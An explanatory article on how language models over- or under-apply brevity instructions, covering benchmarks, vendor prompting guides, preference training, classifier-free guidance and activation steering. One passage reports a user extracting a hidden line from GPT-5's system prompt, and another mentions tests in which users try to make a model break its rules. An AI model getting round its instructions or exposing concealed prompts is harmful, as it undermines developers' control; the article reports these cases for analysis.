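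The median model failed 53% of these tests, and failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. Failures were most common when a memory about the user's education was paired with a question about health. Randomly swapping the memories between tests made failures 2 to 12 times rarer, so the models weren't simply bringing up whatever the prompt contained.

These rates overstate how often the problem occurs in everyday use, because the researchers used an automated search to find combinations that made models fail. They also generated three replies for each test and counted the test as failed if any reply was bad. For a model with the median result, the chance that a single reply fails is therefore between 22% (if every test is equally hard) and 53% (if the model always fails some tests and never fails the others).

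Ignoring memories altogether isn't a good solution. The benchmark has another 100 tests in which the reply should use a memory. GPT-4o failed 53% of these, though it failed only 13% of the tests with irrelevant memories. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both, failing 2% of the tests that needed a memory and 18% of those with irrelevant ones, so a model can learn to distinguish the two situations.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried filtering out memories whose meaning was too far from the question's before the model saw them. With a strict filter, the average failure rate on irrelevant memories fell from 50% to zero, but the failure rate on useful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Telling models to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary had a similar drawback. An automatically optimized prompt gave a better balance by having the model sort memories into directly relevant, relevant as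 context, and irrelevant.

PersistBench provides only indirect evidence about brevity because it wasn't designed to test preferences about length. Suppose a user tells an assistant during a programming session to keep answers short, and the app saves "prefers short answers". A month later, the user asks about the side effects of a new medicine. The saved preference may still apply, unlike a plainly irrelevant memory about school, because the user may want short answers to everything. Whether a two-sentence reply over-applies the preference depends on what the user meant, which the saved note doesn't record.

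### When the model compresses instead of selecting

A writer can shorten a text by leaving out less important points or by squeezing the same points into fewer words. Models often squeeze the wording when the reader would prefer fewer points. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* includes a sample instruction to drop details "that don't change what the reader would do next" and to avoid fragments, abbreviations, jargon and chains of arrows.

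Here are two invented reports on the same repair:

> cfg tz=null → cron skip → no rpt; added tz, tests ok

> The nightly report failed because the settings file had no time zone. I added one, and the tests pass.

Both would fit within Claude Code's 25-word limit. The first is shorter and includes one more cause, the scheduler that skipped the job. The second leaves out the scheduler, and most readers would understand it at once. The first would score better under a word-count check or a reward for short replies.

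Anthropic says models apply brevity instructions too strongly mainly in long tasks with many tool calls. During these tasks, the model makes up labels and abbreviations for what it is working on. The user hasn't seen that work, so a final message in the same shorthand can be incomprehensible. Anthropic therefore suggests a prompt that includes the line "If you have to choose between short and clear, choose clear." Under this prompt, the model can write terse notes between tool calls but should use full sentences in the final summary.

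OpenAI describes a similar problem in GPT-6.2, which can carry shorthand from its reasoning, or from other AI agents it works with, into its final answer. Neither company says how often this happens. Their guides are fairly good evidence that it does, since companies have little reason to invent faults in their own products, but weaker evidence about the cause. Long tasks seem to produce shorthand even when nobody asks for brevity, and an instruction such as "be concise" probably adds to it.

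The habit also makes it harder to notice when a model has applied the instruction too strongly. A reviewer with a list of required facts can spot a missing warning, but a compressed answer may contain every fact on the list and still be hard to understand, like the dense paragraphs Breunig complained about in Fable 5. To check for this, someone who hasn't followed the work needs to read the answer and say what it means.

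### When the default length changes

A brevity instruction that suits one model can be too strong for a successor that writes less by default, and companies change this default often. The table combines descriptions from OpenAI's guides to GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* and *Using GPT-6*, and Anthropic's guides to Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

| Model | Default style, as its developer describes it |
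|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Concise and direct |
| GPT-5.6 | More concise than GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Detailed, with lists and tables |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | More concise and direct than earlier models |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Short for simple lookups, much longer for open-ended work |
| Claude Opus 5 | Longer than earlier Opus models |

In its GPT-5.6 guide, OpenAI advised developers to check whether instructions such as "Be concise" and "Keep it short" were still useful, because they "can sometimes make responses too brief". It recommended keeping them where they reliably gave the right result. GPT-6 Astra returned to detailed answers, so developers who had deleted these instructions for GPT-5.6 may have needed them again. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI again tells developers to revisit "be concise".

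The guides don't quantify these changes, but according to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions, OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant uses about 30% fewer words than GPT-5.3 Instant. Suppose the older model writes 400 words by default and "be concise" cuts this by 40%, to 240. The newer model would write 280 words by default, and the same 40% cut would leave 168. The reply would be 30% shorter than before, though the developer hadn't changed anything. The real change could be smaller, because a model that already writes concisely may have less to cut.

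A numerical limit is less sensitive to such changes, since a model that obeys "at most 100 words" stays within that limit whatever its default length. The effect of settings outside the prompt can also change between model versions. OpenAI lets developers choose low, medium or high verbosity, and says that "low" gives shorter replies on GPT-5.5 than on GPT-5.4.

Even the developer's descriptions of a model's default verbosity can conflict. In its account of the April case, Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 "tends to be quite verbose" compared with its predecessor. But on the day it released the model, the company told Claude Code users that Opus 4.7 "isn't as default-verbose as Opus 4.6" and would give shorter answers to simple questions.

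Both statements could be true if they refer to different kinds of text. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that Opus 4.7 reasons more at higher effort settings, especially late in long sessions, and so produces more output tokens. It added that the model's new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. So token counts could have risen even while some visible answers became shorter. If most of the extra tokens were reasoning, a limit on visible text restricted the wrong part of the output. Anthropic hasn't published how the extra tokens divide between reasoning and visible text.

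Anthropic has adjusted its chat prompt along with its models. Willison noticed that the prompt for Opus 4.7 had new instructions to keep responses concise and caveats brief. For Opus 5, Anthropic also had a safety reason to want shorter answers, because the model's replies in multi-turn safety tests tended to be longer and more detailed than was desirable.

Other style instructions go out of date in the same way. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a long sample instruction against bullet points and heavy formatting, but warns about using it with Fable 5.1. That model already formats less than earlier ones, so the instruction can suppress structure that the content needs. It also writes fewer progress updates during long tasks. Users may see nothing for several minutes, or get a final message that covers only the last step, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 프롬프팅*, the Korean edition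 of Anthropic's guide. Anthropic tells developers to remove any instruction to keep those updates brief, since an instruction that once curbed excessive updates would now reduce the few that Fable 5.1 still writes.

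## Ways to make a brevity instruction hold, and what each costs

A developer who can't rely on "be concise" can reword it, use a setting the vendor provides, repeat it during the conversation, train the model, or change the model's computation while it writes. These remedies address different causes, so one that fixes vague wording may not help if the model gives its system prompt too little weight.

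### Rewording the instruction

Rewording the instruction takes almost no effort and addresses its vagueness. Suppose a broadband company runs a support assistant whose replies are too long. The table gives three replacements for "be concise". The effects are predictions based on the experiments described earlier, none of which compared these wordings.

| Wording | What it should change | Where it may fail |
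|---|---|---|
| "Answer in at most 80 words." | Long replies should shrink to just under 80 words | A ten-step reset procedure may lose some steps |
| "Start with the answer or the next step. Leave out greetings, background and offers of further help. Keep every step, and any warning about charges or lost data." | Padding should go, while length still varies with the question | No word counter can check it, and a reply with many steps stays long |
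| "Customers read these replies on a phone while standing at the router. If they ask for more detail, explain in full." | The model should favor short steps over explanation, even in cases the developer didn't list | The effect depends on what the model infers, so it may differ between models |

A developer can also set different limits for different kinds of request. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* allows three to six sentences for a typical answer, at most two for a simple yes-or-no question, and a short overview paragraph plus up to five bullet points for a complex task. Separate limits are less likely than a single limit to be wrong for most requests, but the model has to work out which one applies.

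Anthropic says that a short instruction about what to leave out works as well on Fable 5 as a list of every unwanted pattern, though its sample instruction runs to about 90 words. It also says that Fable 5 tends to do better when it knows the purpose of a request. A reason can help the model handle exceptions, but the developer has to choose it carefully. "We pay for every word" might give the model grounds for dropping a warning about charges, while "Customers read this on a phone" does not.

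Older advice also recommends showing the model examples. Anthropic now says that examples constrain its newest models to "a certain exploration space", but it was discussing examples of tool use, so the claim applies to writing style only by analogy. For instance, if the broadband company includes one sample reply of 40 words, the model may aim for 40 words even when a customer needs ten steps. Samples of different lengths would show that length should depend on the question.

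### Shortening the rest of the prompt

A brevity instruction sometimes fails because of the other instructions in the prompt. In the best-known case of cutting these back, Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It moved some of the removed text, the guidance on code review and verification, into separate files that the model loads when needed, so those instructions no longer compete with the others in every request.

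OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* gives similar advice. Older prompts often spelled out every step because earlier models needed the help, but the guide warns that this can make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical. It recommends reserving words like "always" and "never" for rules that have no exceptions. By that standard, "never exceed 100 words" suits a service that sends text messages, but a support chat would do better with a rule for when to stop, such as the guide's suggestion to give enough context for the user to understand and trust the answer.

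The advice varies even within one company. In its guide to GPT-6, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can follow longer instructions better, and its sample style prompts are whole paragraphs, including a list of phrases to avoid. OpenAI also warns that Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in other files it reads, and strongly recommends auditing them. A forgotten line such as "explain every change thoroughly" could therefore lengthen Astra's replies more than its predecessor's. None of these guides reports how prompt length affects reply length.

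### Settings and styles from the vendor

Developers can use OpenAI's verbosity setting, which is medium by default, to change the baseline style that an instruction then adjusts. According to OpenAI, the setting defines "a general token range at the system prompt level", and developers and users can still adjust the length within that range through their prompts. The model's approach to reasoning stays mostly the same. OpenAI doesn't publish the ranges, and it says that more concise answers can be better or worse depending on the use. With GPT-5.2, the low setting also produces code with minimal commentary, so a programmer who only wanted shorter chat replies may lose useful comments.

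GPT-5 may also receive a hidden instruction about length, even when a developer supplies a different system prompt. In August 2025, Willison reported in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that a user, Tommy Hughes, had extracted text containing the line "Desired oververbosity for the final answer (not analysis): 3". On this scale, 1 meant the minimal content needed and 10 meant maximum detail with context and perhaps several examples. The model was supposed to treat the number as a default and defer to any length the developer or user requested.

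Willison couldn't confirm the text but thought it was probably accurate because similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before. When he asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity, it answered "about 3/10". OpenAI hasn't said whether the public setting changes this number. If it does, the setting is also an instruction in the context, but one with a defined scale that OpenAI could have trained the model to follow.

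Developers can also set a cap on output tokens, which software enforces. The cap limits spending, but it doesn't make the model plan a shorter answer, so a reply that reaches the cap is cut off, possibly in the middle of a sentence.

Claude Code has a ready-made brevity instruction, an output style called Concise, which Anthropic (2026) added in version 2.1.237, released in the week of 17 August. According to Anthropic's *Output styles*, Claude then states the result in its first sentence, leaves out narration and the closing recap, and answers simple questions in one to three sentences. Error reports, failing test output, security warnings and confirmations of destructive actions keep their full content, and users who ask for an explanation get a complete one. These exceptions are much more specific than those in the word limits that Anthropic withdrew in April.

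The style is still only an instruction, and Anthropic says "nothing enforces it". Claude Code sends it with every request in the main conversation. Most subagents, the separate model sessions that handle parts of a task, have their own system prompts and don't receive the style. A user who sees long text from a subagent may therefore wrongly conclude that the model ignored the style.

Vonk (2026), in *Claude Code ships a concise output style, and I already had one*, notes that Anthropic has published neither the style's wording nor a measurement of how much text it saves. Claude Code 2.1.238 also fixed a fault that made custom styles drift back to the default voice during a session. To users, that fault would have looked just like the model ceasing to follow its instructions. Vonk sees a drawback even when the style works, because it can remove lines such as "I am about to change these four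 files", which give the user a chance to stop a mistake.

### Repeating the instruction

Reminders address an instruction's loss of influence as a conversation grows. Vendors already use them for other purposes. Willison found that OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, adds a prompt at the end of a turn to keep the model working towards the user's goal. For inputs above roughly 10,000 tokens, OpenAI suggests having GPT-5.2 restate the user's constraints before it answers. This puts the constraints close to the answer, but restating them in the visible reply makes the reply longer, which works against a brevity instruction.

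The recoveries in *SEQUOR* and Qwen3-32B's gain from repeated constraints are fairly good evidence that repeating an instruction helps models follow it, though Qwen3-32B also solved fewer mathematics problems. Neither experiment tested the instruction "be concise".

A 30-token reminder in each of 50 turns adds only 1,500 tokens to the context. The reminder's position affects the amount of processing more than its length does. Vonk notes that adding an instruction as a new message leaves the cache intact, whereas changing the system prompt makes the software reprocess the whole request.

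A reminder can also contradict what the customer has just asked for. If a customer asks for a full explanation and the software then adds "keep replies short", the reminder becomes the newest instruction in the context. Wording it as "keep replies short unless the customer has asked for more" avoids the conflict.

Another form of repetition is to have the model check its own draft. Mu and colleagues fed each reply back to Llama 3.1 8B with instructions to edit it so that it followed the system prompt better. The model's score on System-IFEval rose from 66.2% to 70.4%, but its score fell from 54.9% to 50.5% on a test in which users try to make it break its rules. For brevity, a program could count the words and request a second draft only when the first is too long, which would limit the extra processing and delay to those replies.

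### Training in which the longer answer can lose

Prompts and settings don't change the model's habits. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from researchers at Meta and New York University, describes a way to change them through preference training, in which the choice of the better of two answers depends on the length limit in the prompt.

The researchers first measured how well existing models kept to a word limit. They had three strong models answer 802 general requests without a limit. For each request, they then used the word count of the shortest answer as the limit and stated it in a sentence before the request. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49.3% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 37.0% and Llama 3 8B Instruct 7.0%. GPT-4 Turbo failed this often even though the instruction shortened its average reply by about a third, from 277 words to 187.

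The researchers built the training data from pairs of answers that people had already ranked. If people preferred a 180-word answer to a 90-word one, for example, the method keeps that pair and adds two copies with different length limits.

| Limit in the prompt | Answer that wins |
|---|---|
| None | 180 words |
| 190 words | 180 words |
| 130 words | 90 words |

The first added limit is always ten words more than the length of the longer answer, so both answers satisfy it and people's preference stands. The second is a random number between the two lengths, so the longer answer breaks it and loses. If people preferred the longer answer, the same pair now appears with opposite results, and the model can't fit both by learning a general preference for long or short text. It has to use the limit. If people preferred the shorter answer, it wins in all three cases.

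The researchers began with 3,200 pairs and excluded 223 in which the lengths differed by fewer than ten words. They made 5,954 new pairs from the other 2,977. People had preferred the longer answer in 1,894 of the original pairs, so the method should reverse the result 1,894 times. The paper reports 1,083 reversals, which looks like a mistake because that is its count of pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer.

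They then used direct preference optimization, once on the original pairs alone and once with the new pairs added. GPT-4 judged each reply against the shortest answer from the three strong models, and any reply over the limit lost automatically.

| Starting model | Over the limit, original pairs | Over the limit, new pairs added | Wins, original pairs | Wins, new pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
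| Llama 2 70B, base | 65.8% | 7.1% | 4.6% | 13.6% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 15.1% | 2.7% | 10.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 58.1% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.1% | 3.1% | 25.1% | 25.6% |

The win rates rose mostly because fewer answers lost automatically for exceeding the limit. In the first row, the model trained on the original pairs won 4.6% of all comparisons but kept to the limit in only 34.2% of them, so it won about 13.5% of the comparisons in which it kept to the limit. The model trained on the new pairs won 14.6% of such comparisons. The training therefore made the model keep to the limit more often without making its answers noticeably better or worse.

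Training on the reversed pairs teaches a model when to be brief, and it also left the default style largely alone. Without a limit, the first model's replies averaged 211 words after training on the original pairs and 220 after training on the reversed ones. The length penalty of Park and colleagues, which makes a model briefer in general, shortened default replies to 187 words at the stronger of the two reported settings but still left 45.0% of replies over a stated limit.

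When the researchers cut every limit to a tenth, so that 200 words became 20, the model trained on the original pairs broke nearly all of them. The model trained with the new pairs broke fewer than 10%, even though few of its training limits had been under 50 words.

However, all the training and test limits were maximum word counts worded the same way, so *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* doesn't show that the models would respond equally well to "keep it under 100 words", let alone to "be concise" in a system message. The method also doesn't transfer directly to "be concise". A reversed pair rewards the answer that people thought was worse. That is right for a firm limit, but after "be concise" it could teach the model to prefer a poor short answer to a good long one. A developer would need pairs in which the shorter answer also contains what the reader needs, and a person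 or model would have to judge which pairs qualify.

### Later training methods

More recent work uses reinforcement learning. In LARFT, Zhang and colleagues gave each reply the reward

max(0, 1 − |length − target| ÷ target)

so that an 80-word reply to a request for 100 words earns 0.8. Alongside this, the model practised counting the words in its own replies. The training set had 8,732 prompts with targets from 10 to 4,000 words.

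Llama 3.1 8B's length score on LIFEBench rose from 43.9 to 67.4 with the reward alone and to 77.5 with counting practice added. The reward alone also made the model worse at following other instructions, and its IFEval score fell from 85.9 to 73.4. With counting practice added, it fell only to 81.4. LARFT lowered scores by an average of 1.45 points across four models and four general tests, but Llama 3.1 8B's score on school mathematics dropped from 82.5 to 74.5.

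Imitation did worse on short targets. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on example replies of the right length, its average error on a test of short limits rose from 12.7 to 54.4. They suspect that the long examples dominated the training, and that a model learns little about a limit if it never sees a reply that breaks it. The reversed pairs above include such replies.

The LARFT reward suits requests for a particular length better than requests for brevity. With a target of 100 words, replies of 40 and 160 words both score 0.4. A model trained only on this reward could learn to pad a complete 40-word answer.

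*LACONIC* (2026) comes closer to training a general preference for short output. It subtracts a length penalty from the reward and adjusts that penalty during training, whereas earlier methods kept it fixed. Its main target is unnecessarily long reasoning. The method could help a developer whose model is always too wordy, but it changes the model's default length and doesn't teach the model to follow a particular user's request for brevity.

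### Amplifying the system prompt

If a model understands an instruction but gives it too little weight, software can strengthen the instruction's effect while the model writes. Classifier-free guidance, a technique borrowed from image generation, runs the model twice for each token, once with the system prompt and once without it. Mu and colleagues combined the two predictions as follows:

score(token) = log p(token | without prompt) + γ × [log p(token | with prompt) − log p(token | without prompt)]

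With γ = 1, the two "without" terms cancel and the model writes as usual. A larger γ exaggerates the system prompt's effect. Mu and colleagues also excluded any token whose probability, with the prompt present, was less than a tenth of the most likely token's. Otherwise the formula could favor a very unlikely token just because the prompt had made it slightly more likely.

Suppose that, at a point where a reply could end, the model gives the end token a 10% chance without "be concise" and 30% with it. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, γ = 2 raises the chance of stopping to 62%. If the instruction doesn't change the probabilities, no value of γ will help. If a loose limit such as 1,000 words makes replies longer, the method will make them even longer.

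The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it and after Mu and colleagues trained it on realistic examples and preference pairs. "Best" is the highest score across values of γ up to 2.

| Test | As released, γ = 1 | As released, best | After training, γ = 1 | After training, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten cases | 51.9% | 57.7% | 66.5% | 68.2% |
| Distractors | 63.3% | 78.8% | 81.3% | 83.9% |
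| System-IFEval | 66.6% | 77.2% | 84.0% | 85.1% |

Picking the best value after seeing the scores can make a method look better than it is, but this matters little for the released model, which scores 57.7%, 78.2% and 77.0% with a single setting of γ = 1.7. On System-IFEval, the same model had scored 77.9% when the constraints were in the user message. Guidance closed nearly all of the gap between system-message and user-message placement, which supports the view that the model could follow those constraints but gave the system message too little weight. Once training had corrected most of this, guidance added little.

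None of these tests measured brevity. Leaving out the whole system prompt in the second run also strengthens everything else in it, such as a persona or an instruction to recommend the company's products. To strengthen only the request for brevity, a developer could leave out just that line. Mu and colleagues tried something similar on a rule-following test. Omitting only the rules raised the score from 62.3% to 64.0%, while omitting the whole system prompt never raised it above 63.0%. Differences this small could be chance.

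The method roughly doubles the computation for each token. It also requires access to the model's token probabilities, so it is practical mainly for open models. OpenAI, for example, doesn't return these probabilities from GPT-6 models when they reason before answering.

### Steering the model's internal state

Another method changes the network's hidden states directly. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, took a set of requests and ran each one with and without a sentence such as "The answer should be brief". At a chosen layer, they subtracted the hidden state without the sentence from the one with it, then averaged the differences:

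v = average of (h with instruction − h without instruction)

Averaging removes most of what is specific to each request and leaves a direction associated with brevity. While the model answered new requests, the researchers added c × v ÷ |v| to the hidden state at that layer for every token, where c sets the strength.

With no length instruction in the prompt, a small model called Phi-3 answered a request for a film plot in 324 words. The answer fell to 228 words at a vector scale of c = 5, 81 words at c = 20, and a single 23-word sentence at c = 40. Larger values also produced shorter answers across 50 requests. Unlike "be concise", this method lets the developer adjust length by degrees, but a given value of c doesn't correspond to a fixed word count, and a new model would need its own vector and scale.

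Stolfo and colleagues also tried steering when the prompt already contained a limit of one to five sentences. At c = 20, the model kept to the limit more often for all five limits. Anything that shortens replies will bring more of them under a maximum, so this doesn't prove that the model had understood the limit and failed to act on it. Their positive results with requests for an exact length are harder to explain by shortening alone.

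Other, more direct evidence shows that models represent length instructions internally. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into separate features. When the prompt asked for one, two or three sentences, the five most active features included two that were absent without the instruction. The same two appeared for all three lengths, so they may encode that a limit exists but not what it is.

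A model can also represent an instruction in a way that works against it. Stolfo and colleagues built a vector from instructions to avoid a word and found that adding it made the word more likely to appear. Subtracting a vector built from instructions to include the word worked better. One model told not to use "step" still wrote "By following these steps", but avoided the word when the researchers steered it away. Instructions to leave out bullet points or disclaimers might also have the opposite effect, though the researchers didn't test those.

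These results, along with the models that correctly restated a rule they had just broken, suggest that most failures don't happen because the model failed to register the instruction. This evidence doesn't show what goes wrong between registering the instruction and writing the reply.

Steering requires access to the model's internals and a search for a suitable layer. In tests with format instructions, it slightly lowered average quality scores, and in a few cases the model repeated itself or produced nonsense. Constant steering also pushes every reply towards brevity by the same amount, including a support assistant's warning that a reset will delete the customer's settings.

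### Testing one line at a time

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, its effect depends on the model, the rest of the prompt and the questions people ask. The most useful test compares the full prompt with versions that each lack one line, using the same questions throughout. For each line, the developer records

change in length = average length with the line − average length without it

change in quality = average score with the line − average score without it

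This kind of test exposed the harm from Claude Code's April word limits after the original evaluations had missed it.

Removing prompt lines one at a time can mislead when two of them have the same effect. Suppose a prompt contains both "be concise" and "keep answers short", and replies average 150 words with either line or both, but 300 with neither. Deleting just one doesn't change the length, so each looks useless. A developer who then deletes both will double the length of the replies. Related lines therefore need to be tested by removing them together.

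The questions should include some that need long answers, some that contain a false assumption, and some in which the user asks for more detail. A few should come late in a conversation. Unlike a single average, separate results for each group will show whether the instruction removes padding from simple answers or necessary steps from difficult ones.

Length is much easier to measure than quality. If the difference in length between two versions' replies to the same question has a standard deviation of 80 words, 100 questions are enough to estimate the average change to within about 16 words, but far too few to reveal a small loss in quality. A quick way to look for such a loss is to read the replies that shrank the most, because they are the most likely to be missing a step or warning.
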